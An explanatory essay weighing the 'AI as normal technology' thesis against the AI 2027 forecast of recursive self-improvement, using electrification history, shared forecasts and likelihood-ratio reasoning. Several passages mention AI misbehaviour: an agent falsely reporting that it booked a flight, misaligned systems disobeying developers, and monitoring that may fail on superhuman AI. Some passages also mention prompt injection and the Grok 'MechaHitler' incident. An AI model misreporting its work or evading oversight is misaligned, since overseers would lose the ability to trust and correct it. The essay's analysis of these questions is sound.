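# Is AI behaving like a normal technology? The thesis checked against 2023 to 2026

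## What does it mean to call AI a normal technology?

The normal-technology thesis is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will unfold over decades and can stay under human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 15 April 2025. Two weeks earlier, a small group of forecasters had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and soon surpass human abilities. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor later that year in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The opposing position, called the abnormal-technology view after that title, is that AI will break the pattern of past technologies in both speed and power.

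A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Economists' lists run from the waterwheel and the steam engine to lasers and the internet. The lists are so long that David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, wondered whether there could have been that many revolutions. Few people on either side of the debate would leave AI off such a list, but the two sides disagree about how much can be learned about AI from the earlier technologies.

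### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims. They describe present-day AI as a tool, and they think that picturing it as a humanlike mind explains little about its effects on society. They predict that it will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, even as systems grow far more capable than those of 2025. They expect economic and social change to take decades, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. They recommend that people treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which in their view requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They favour a policy of resilience, meaning institutions that can adapt quickly to harms nobody foresaw.

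Narayanan and Kapoor predict what they regard as the median outcome. They attach no probabilities to it and decline to predict what comes afterwards. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Mixing a forecast with advice makes the forecast harder to check. In *Lab vs. Life*, the technology writer Steve Newman reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will not abandon caution and take humans out of the loop. If a government abolished safety testing and AI then took over diagnosis within two years, the forecast would have failed, even though the advice might look sounder than before.

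The three claims rest on a view that *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls the core of the thesis: a long causal chain separates a gain in AI's capabilities from any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, firms and governments have many points at which to steer the outcome.

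### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, adapting the classic theory of how innovations spread. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the next large language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and widespread use of the tool by law firms is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed limits, or constraints outside the AI system, slow every stage. Narayanan lists these limits by stage in his slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

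*Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers slow it by herding around popular ideas. For many decades the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, and a single design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas struggle more to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years when the essay appeared. By this argument, much of that growth may not have contributed to progress.

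*Innovation* turns a method into a product. The main limit at this stage is reliability, since a system that can do a task once may not do it every time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. But legal practice differs from answering exam questions, and a research tool that occasionally invents a precedent can ruin a case. Developers often cannot close this gap in the laboratory. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement had to work on real roads, at a scale that safety allowed, before it yielded the data for the next one. Newman gives a small example of a problem that emerged only in real use, when a group of Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and honked at one another incessantly. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against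 itself, passed the best humans in a few hours.

*Adoption* is the decision by a person or a firm to use the product. It takes time because users have to learn which tasks suit the tool, how it fails, and how to work around the failures. In a 2025 interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan pointed to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. About a year after the first of them came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used one on a given day. OpenAI had deployed the capability, meaning it had made it available, but most people had not adopted it. In high-consequence tasks, where errors are costly or dangerous, safety testing and regulation slow the decision further.

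*Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, together with the changes in organisations, laws and norms that it requires. Narayanan calls the adaptation of whole industries the most time-consuming step. The law firm, for example, may have an excellent research tool and still bill by the hour, train its juniors on the work the tool now does, and answer to courts whose rules assume that a human read the cases. No firm can change all of that alone. Coordination can fail for decades even when everyone sees the harm in delay. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

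The stages also feed back into one another. Inventors learn what to work on from products, and product makers learn from users, so the early stages cannot get far ahead of the late ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore believe their argument would hold however much the development of AI methods sped up. A laboratory that produced new methods ten times as fast would still have to wait to learn from users and institutions what was wrong with the old ones.

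### Forty years from power station to productivity

Narayanan uses factory electrification as the precedent for the last stage. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network article about the economic historian Paul David's work.

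A steam-powered factory had a single huge engine, which drove an entire production line through shafts and belts. Owners therefore stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Early electric factories largely kept this arrangement. In a system engineers called group drive, an electric motor turned one section of shafting, which powered a related group of machines. Many owners only added motors to their existing equipment, so the gains were small.

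The large gains came with unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine. Once power travelled by wire, a factory no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, or walls strong enough to hold them up. Builders could construct light, single-storey plants and place the machines in the order materials passed through them. Managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the transition from 1880 to 1930 and considers the energy savings less important than the greater output industry obtained from each unit of capital and labour.

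The economist Chad Syverson has pointed out, in a talk covered by Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), that at least half of American factories had no electricity until 1919, three decades after the first working alternating-current motor. David and Wright put electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity grew faster as electricity spread. For some thirty years, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

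Owners waited mostly because the old plants still worked, and tearing down a serviceable steam-era factory did not pay, however good the replacement. Electricity rates also fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917, as large central stations took over from generators inside individual plants. That shift depended on political changes that let utilities escape regulation by individual towns and raise capital for regional networks. In the 1920s, conditions favoured investment in new buildings, and labour was expensive. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. David and Wright argue that the surge depended on both the motor and a labour market that rewarded its use.

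Factory electrification is close to an ideal case for the normal-technology thesis, because almost everything that delayed it lay outside the electric motor. Its eventual effect was enormous despite the delay. It is a weaker guide to timing, because much of the lag came from buildings and machinery that take decades to wear out, whereas an office can use AI through computers and a network it already owns. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that habits, workflows and rules are also slow to change, but that is a separate claim that the history of factories cannot prove.

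### What "normal" does not mean

A "normal" technology can still have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of the essay, and in their later guide they place their expectations about work towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. They also write there that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their opposition to the idea that AI is an exception to history.

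Calling AI normal also doesn't mean its effects are predictable. Cars and social media had consequences that no one could have predicted from the technology alone, and chatbots have already had some too, such as AI companions and the delusions people call "AI psychosis". For example, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, wrote a forecast in 2021 of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate and its social predictions mostly wrong in direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded that the social ones were.

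Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so calling AI "normal" does not imply that progress has stalled. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. By their reasoning, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. This position is consistent, but it means that most AI news can neither confirm nor refute the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that many readers find it almost tautological.

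Critics who otherwise agree on little have objected to the word "normal." *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a foreseeable future where chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, and asks what would be normal about that. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that AI may spread slowly but argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from every earlier one. The piece argues that AI imitates human thought, whereas previous technologies complemented it, so electricity may be the wrong comparison.

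In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, attacks the label from the opposite side. She does not believe that AI works as advertised. She argues that calling it normal places it in a familiar story in which technology advances in one direction, people call that direction progress, and nobody considers refusing it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who traced how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, so her criticism applies better to the word "normal" than to their argument, although they do say that AI is not going away.

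### The abnormal-technology view

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, bases its forecast on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. In its scenario, the loop starts inside an AI company, which trains a model that can do much of its own researchers' work and sets many copies of it to work on a successor. The copies find better training methods sooner than people would have, so the successor arrives earlier, and it is an even better researcher. Not every gain in the loop requires a brilliant idea. In one mechanism that Newman takes from the scenario, large numbers of AI researchers watch training experiments closely and stop the unpromising ones early, which frees computing power for the rest. After enough rounds, the company has a superintelligence, a system that greatly surpasses human abilities.

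In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expects such a loop to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation in AI research would increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project accepts this but does not find it reassuring, because exponential growth has no jumps either. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still a bad place to ski.

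In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps defined "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that learns, adapts and acts on its own at least as well as top humans in virtually every task. This shared definition did not settle what would follow from building AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier that year, in *AGI is not a milestone*, that a company's announcement of AGI, under any definition, would change nothing for businesses or policymakers, because the technology would still have to spread at the pace of human institutions.

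Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They took this as evidence that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes matter. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a prediction tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, while a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan can just type it in. Alexander, who is a doctor, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly, mostly without any decision by an institution.

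The reply gives a cruder example of how caution may matter little. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which declared itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

The scenario still works if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, because it depends on only three groups of adopters: the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The laboratories matter most. They face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can start using a new model the day they finish it, even if hospitals are slow to adopt it.

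### Is the bottleneck outside the system or inside it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the binding limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people and institutions, which societies restrict for good reason. In office work the obstacle is often more mundane. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the slow part, such as regulatory approval, stays as slow as before. Because of this view, they discuss self-improvement only briefly in the essay, which surprised Alexander. Narayanan told O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement, if it came, would follow the usual pattern.

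The AI Futures Project argues that what look like laws of technological change are shortcomings of current AI that better AI will not have. Its main example is driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so nothing about roads required self-driving cars to take two decades. They took that long because AI needs far more data than a human to learn the same thing, and data efficiency can improve. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument about social knowledge. ChatGPT holds a few hundred million conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently could learn a great deal from them without running experiments.

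Intelligence itself would then overcome any remaining barriers. For example, a superintelligent system could help its owners persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, calls this disagreement the "diffusion crux". It gives the general argument for speed, which is that highly capable systems might adapt themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. Electric motors could not redesign the layout of the factories that housed them, so if AI can do the equivalent, the forty-year lag is a much weaker precedent.

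The driving example shows less than it is meant to. Better data efficiency would shorten the training of a driverless car, but a regulator would still want to see a safety record, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years whoever designs it. However, many of the external limits are human decisions, so they last only as long as people choose to keep them. A regulator can waive a trial, and a firm can skip a review. If the firm gains by doing so, its competitors may feel they have to follow. Newman recalls how Uber disregarded the taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this dependence on human choice when they write that many of the limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to it.

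Narayanan and Kapoor regard the two accounts as rival explanations of how technology changes society rather than as points on a scale. They expect that if their own account is wrong, it will be entirely wrong. In a footnote, they add that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

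## Which predictions tell the two views apart?

Events are unlikely to show soon which view is right, because both camps predict nearly the same world for the next few years. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who took part, wrote the first draft of the joint statement of November 2025, which the two camps then revised together.

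### What both camps expected by 2029

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) predicted that AI would soon "saturate" most existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems used to compare models, by matching or beating human experts on every task. They thought a single system might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, then the leading models. Those benchmarks included SWE-Bench, which tests whether a system can fix real software faults.

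They also agreed that they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably do errands such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose a departure time the customer dislikes but will not book a trip to London by accident. An AI agent might get stuck on the website, give up, and falsely report that it had booked the flight.

Both camps thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They wrote that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

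They reached this forecast for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI any time soon. The AI 2027 team only barely agreed, since Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. They also accept that AI behaves like a normal technology until it comes close to strong AGI. Until then, people whose task is taken over by AI can usually move to another, and automating one step of AI research speeds up progress only moderately because some other step still limits the pace.

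Most AI news before 2029 therefore fits both views, whether it is a record exam score or a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. The camps do disagree about what a high score means. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks have poor construct validity: they do not measure what people take them to measure. They say a perfect score on SWE-Bench would not show that a system could replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that scores overstate usefulness but puts the gap smaller. It treats two benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. So even if AI completely saturated the benchmarks, the camps would still disagree about whether the tests had measured anything that matters.

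### How much an observation should count

The likelihood ratio is a way to calculate how far an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. In this case:

odds after = odds before × (probability under the abnormal-technology view ÷ probability under the normal-technology thesis)

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the two views, and AI saturates the benchmarks of 2025 by the end of 2028. The reader had put the chance of this at 90% under the abnormal-technology view and 80% under the normal-technology thesis. The ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, so the probability of the abnormal-technology view rises from 50% to 53%. The change is small, even if the event fills the news for months, because the reader thought it likely under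 both views.

Now suppose that, by the same date, a leading AI company lets AI systems lead research teams and spend large sums without routine human approval. The reader gave this a 60% probability under the abnormal-technology view and 10% under the thesis. The ratio is 6, so the probability of the abnormal-technology view rises from 50% to 86%. If no leading company does this, the ratio is 40 ÷ 90, and the probability falls from 50% to 31%.

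A forecast that both camps share can still separate them if it fails. Suppose the chance of no strong AGI before 2029 is 98% under the thesis and 60% under the abnormal-technology view, and that we start by giving each view a 50% probability. If no strong AGI arrives, the probability of the abnormal-technology view falls to 38%. If it does arrive, that probability rises to 95%, because the outcome was 20 times as likely under that view (40% against 2%). Each year without strong AGI therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis only a little, while its arrival before 2029 would be strong evidence against them. The same reasoning applies to the shared expectation about new science. If AI makes independent discoveries before 2029, both camps will have been wrong, but the evidence will favour whichever camp had thought such discoveries more likely.

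Ratios can mislead when someone counts the same evidence twice. Ten benchmark records with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise the probability from 50% to 76% if they were independent, but if one new model sets all ten, they amount to little more than one observation. A ratio also compares only two views, and both could be wrong about something important. For example, AI might spread through the economy very quickly without ever speeding up its own development.

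The AI Futures Project complains that a real calculation would need a probability of transformative AI by some date, and that it could not get one from Narayanan and Kapoor for any date. It guessed from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they had a delay of 50 to 100 years in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that scenarios for particular years make sense only within the other camp's worldview. When the AI 2027 team asks them what 2027 will look like, they say it will look much like 2025.

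Narayanan proposed another method in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The two discuss how forecasters like questions with a clear yes or no answer, which tend to be very narrow. Narayanan would rather test whole worldviews. Each side would name a collection of indicators, researchers would gather the data, and people would judge which worldview fits the data better. This leaves more room for argument than a calculation does, so it matters that both sides commit themselves in advance.

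### Where the camps disagree

The predictions in the table come from Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay and later guide, the AI Futures Project's reply, and the joint statement. Each is a discriminating prediction, meaning that the two views give it clearly different probabilities, although some will tell the views apart only years from now.

| Subject | Normal-technology thesis | Abnormal-technology view | By when |
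|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | Hours of use grow slowly, as people change their habits and workflows | Hours of use grow quickly, and even brief use can matter a great deal | Thesis: over decades. Opposing view: soon, with no date |
| Productivity | Gradual yearly gains, as with electricity or the internet | Gradual gains until strong AGI, then a radical break | Thesis: over decades. Opposing view: a break more likely than not by 2035 |
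| Forecasting and persuasion | AI does not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests | AI can pass the best humans at both, though perhaps not by much in forecasting | Neither camp gives a date |
| Agents in real work | AI continues to fail unpredictably at simple tasks well after 2035 | Developers fix these failures | Opposing view: plausibly by 2030, probably by 2035 |
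| AI-driven research | Automation increases gradually, and outside limits keep it from producing superintelligence | Automated research speeds up dramatically and produces superintelligence | Opposing view: the loop begins between 2027 and 2035 |
| High-consequence tasks | Slow diffusion remains the norm | The most aggressive users set the pace, often without their institutions | Opposing view: already under way in 2025 |
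| Ease of control | Audits, monitoring and limits on access are enough | These methods work on weaker systems and fail on superhuman ones | A full test comes only near strong AGI |

Several of these predictions depend heavily on the choice of measure. The AI Futures Project expects hours of use to rise quickly but doubts that hours show how much a technology matters. It points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. It suggests that the amount people will pay for AI may be a better measure. Slow growth in hours would therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor by their own measure but would be only weak evidence against the opposing view.

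In high-consequence fields, researchers have to look at tasks as well as professions. A survey finding that most doctors use AI would count heavily against the thesis if they let it choose treatments, but would have little bearing on the dispute if they use it to transcribe dictated notes, because Narayanan and Kapoor never expected that kind of task to change slowly. Asking for a second opinion falls in between. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a sensible use, because even an unreliable system can catch errors, while the AI Futures Project describes it as a deeper and more intimate use of AI than a hospital's risk score.

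Predictions also have to separate what AI can do from its effects on jobs, because one kind of prediction can be right while the other is wrong. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By the time of the slides, forecasters expected the profession to grow for decades, but Narayanan did not attribute this to any identified ability in which radiologists still beat AI.

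The thesis's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are the most open to refutation because they concern only ability, not how fast institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the error in political forecasts comes from chance in the events, which limits accuracy, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It argues that in 1980, professional pundits would have looked like the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found ways to combine many people's estimates into forecasts that beat those of single individuals.

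Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes the use of tools, including AI. Better AI would then improve both sides of the comparison, which makes their prediction harder to refute. For a fair test, researchers would have to decide beforehand who takes part, what software participants may use and how large a lead counts as meaningful. In tests of persuasion, participants must also have something substantial to lose if they are persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise one set of experiments in which some participants stood to lose only a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

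The prediction about control is the hardest to check early. Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making its behaviour match human intentions, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But both camps agree in the joint statement that AI systems will go on being misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, so neither would be surprised by a system that disobeys its developers. They differ on whether monitoring and restricted access will still contain such behaviour as systems become more capable.

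The AI Futures Project explains its doubts with a comparison to espionage. Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which programs they can trust and that attackers have limited resources. An intelligence agency cannot assume this about its own staff, so it has to consider their loyalty as well as the security of its passwords. The AI Futures Project thinks developers of superhuman AI would be in the same position. Success in controlling today's AI systems would not refute that argument, but repeated failures would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

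### Can the thesis fail?

Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about several of these predictions and still keep the thesis. In their view, anyone who accepts that there is a long causal chain between AI capabilities and effects accepts the thesis, whatever the specific effects are. They call this a very weak claim, which explains why many readers find it "almost tautological".

A wide range of outcomes counts as normal. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to deal with, job losses, a chaotic period before safety rules catch up, and arms races between attackers and defenders. His precedents are railways, oil, farm machinery and meatpacking. Thompson offers the list in support of the essay, which he calls some of the best writing on AI. But if the thesis is compatible with a bubble or no bubble, neither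 outcome is evidence for it.

Even what counts as human control is unclear. In 2025 Cotra described a world in which chief executives keep their titles but have to let AI make all their decisions, because every competitor does. Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world" and compared it to the way companies came to depend on the internet. A year later he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, however well the AI behaves. The two remarks are compatible, since a human is still formally in charge in Cotra's example. However, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reasonably asks what "normal" excludes if it includes Cotra's world. One could make the prediction more precise by asking how often executives overrule the AI's advice, and what happens to their companies when they do.

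Some of the thesis's claims can be proved wrong. oliviahelens expects evidence to falsify the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept in the joint statement that their whole thesis will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, by late 2035.

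This is a real concession, but the condition would be hard to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so success in a laboratory would not meet it. They have also argued that people may be unable to tell whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact. And they allow that strong AGI could arrive gradually, in which case their framework would remain helpful. By the time everyone agreed that the condition had been met, the upheaval that AI 2027 warns of would already have begun, so a government that wanted to prepare for it would need earlier evidence.

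The abnormal-technology view has a similar weakness. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer objects that nobody has set criteria for recognising the "singularity", the point at which AI's progress escapes human control, so nobody can declare a prediction about it wrong. *AI 2027* is less open to this objection than many forecasts, because it gives dates and its authors have signed a shared definition of strong AGI. Its forecast fails if no self-improvement loop has begun by 2035.

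They can still revise the dates. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something, but if the dates kept moving back this quickly, the forecasts might never be proved wrong.

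theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that each view becomes almost a tautology once people settle whether AI can do everything a human can, only better. The argument is a small proof by induction. Assume that AI does everything better than people, and that AI ends up with any job it does better. It then takes all existing jobs. If this creates new jobs, it takes those as well, and so on. If AI cannot do everything better, some jobs remain for people. On this account, the only thing left to argue about is capability.

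Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the second assumption, since they deny that a job passes to AI as soon as AI can do it better. The proof by induction also gives no dates. It would hold whether the handover took three years or sixty, but three years would vindicate AI 2027, while sixty would look much like electrification.

### Did the claim narrow?

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

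The framework previously covered self-improvement, but under the new wording self-improvement might end the framework's usefulness. This is a smaller retreat than the wording alone suggests, because the guide's footnote on self-improvement had already conceded much of this point. Narayanan also kept his main prediction in the keynote. He argued that even if a company achieved self-improvement within a year, no milestone in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He thought the reorganisation of work had not really started even in software engineering, where people took up AI early.

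To defend this position, Narayanan separated self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of them implies any of the others. "Self-improvement" can also describe very different achievements. A model might propose changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work, which Narayanan considers a grander version of the automated tuning researchers have used for years. At the other extreme, AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into improving it. He expects self-improvement in the near term to help mainly with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, rather than with creativity, for which researchers do not have clear tests.

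His theory seems to have changed less than his estimate of how near self-improvement is. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said the field was nowhere close to it. In 2026 he called it achievable in the laboratory and said he took the companies pursuing it seriously. Others had become more confident too. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

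The phrase "unless and until" has little predictive value, because any account based on past patterns is correct until the patterns break. The claim about laboratory milestones is much easier to prove wrong, because AI 2027 predicts rapid upheaval once AI fully automates AI research. If a company reaches that point, the thesis will pass its hardest test if work elsewhere still changes over decades, and it will fail if most office jobs disappear within three years, despite any caveat about discontinuities. The keynote therefore narrowed the general statement of the thesis but left Narayanan with a prediction that is easier to refute than the guide's, since he now allows that the test might come soon.

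Anyone scoring that prediction will also need to define AGI carefully. Narayanan told the ICML audience that he agreed, in one sense, with people who say AGI is already here. He meant that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they stopped improving. That is far from the strong AGI described in the joint statement, so he was not conceding that he had been wrong.

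### What would change each camp's mind

In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan named several observations that would count against his view, most of which would come well before strong AGI. One was evidence that training in games or simulations carries over to open-ended real-world tasks. If developers could build a reliable wedding planner, or a system that drafts an effective legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory, much of what limits the speed of innovation would disappear.

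Cotra asked about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and costly to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He would also reconsider if a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights appeared in 2025 or 2026 and worked well enough out of the box for him to want it. Building one would mean overcoming about half a dozen obstacles in one or two years, including unreliability, high cost and prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent.

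Cotra's worry makes ordinary adoption figures less informative. She fears that AI companies will use their systems mainly for AI research and put minimal effort into products until the research produces something far more capable. The public would see slow adoption almost until then. She asks where explosive consequences might first occur, and one place would be enough. Narayanan's account deals largely with how long change takes to reach the whole economy, including its most cautious parts. A hospital that still works as it did in 2023 is evidence about how fast change spreads, but hardly any evidence about where explosive consequences might begin.

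They also disagreed about why AI is unreliable, a difference that is easier to test. Cotra suspects that AI lacks one or two general abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once AI has them, reliability could improve in many kinds of work almost at once. Narayanan expects much of the learning to happen in real use, separately in each industry and sometimes in each organisation. Cotra's view would gain support if a new model suddenly became dependable at bookkeeping, travel booking and legal drafting without special training in each, and Narayanan's would if reliability improved one trade at a time, after long periods of use.

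Testing this requires measures that most benchmarks lack. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Narayanan explained in his keynote that an agent with a score of 70% might succeed every time on seven tasks out of ten, so a firm can safely give it those seven. Or it might fail at random three times in ten on every task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team also measures whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell that it has failed, and whether people can undo the damage.

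In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a plan to extend their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs and compares tests of AI agents, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents became capable enough to transform a particular field. They regard crossing such a threshold as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. A crossed threshold would therefore not refute them, but it would provide a date from which to measure how long adoption takes. Suppose the leaderboard showed that agents could do most of an insurance clerk's work reliably. If insurers then took fifteen years to reorganise, the delay would support the thesis, because weak technology could not explain it. If they took eighteen months, the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have turned out to be low.

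For AI research, Narayanan's team has begun what it calls open-world evaluations, which replace fixed test questions with open-ended projects. In one, still in progress in July 2026, agents receive a few thousand dollars and a machine learning research problem that human researchers have already solved and written a paper about. The paper is not yet public, so the agents cannot copy the answer, and the judges have spent months thinking about the question. AI 2027 relies more on benchmarks of research and software tasks, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, so strong results on both kinds of test would be harder for either camp to dismiss than results on one.

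Another indicator is whether attackers or defenders in cybersecurity gain more as AI improves. Narayanan said that if attackers began to gain more, this would suggest that AI had reached a level of capability at which developers should consider slowing down. He wanted regular contests between automated attack and defence, and pointed to the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran for two years until 2016. Its programs had to protect complex systems without human help and respond within seconds. An advantage for attackers would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case that society can absorb AI's risks, but it would not show that the economy was changing faster than they expect.

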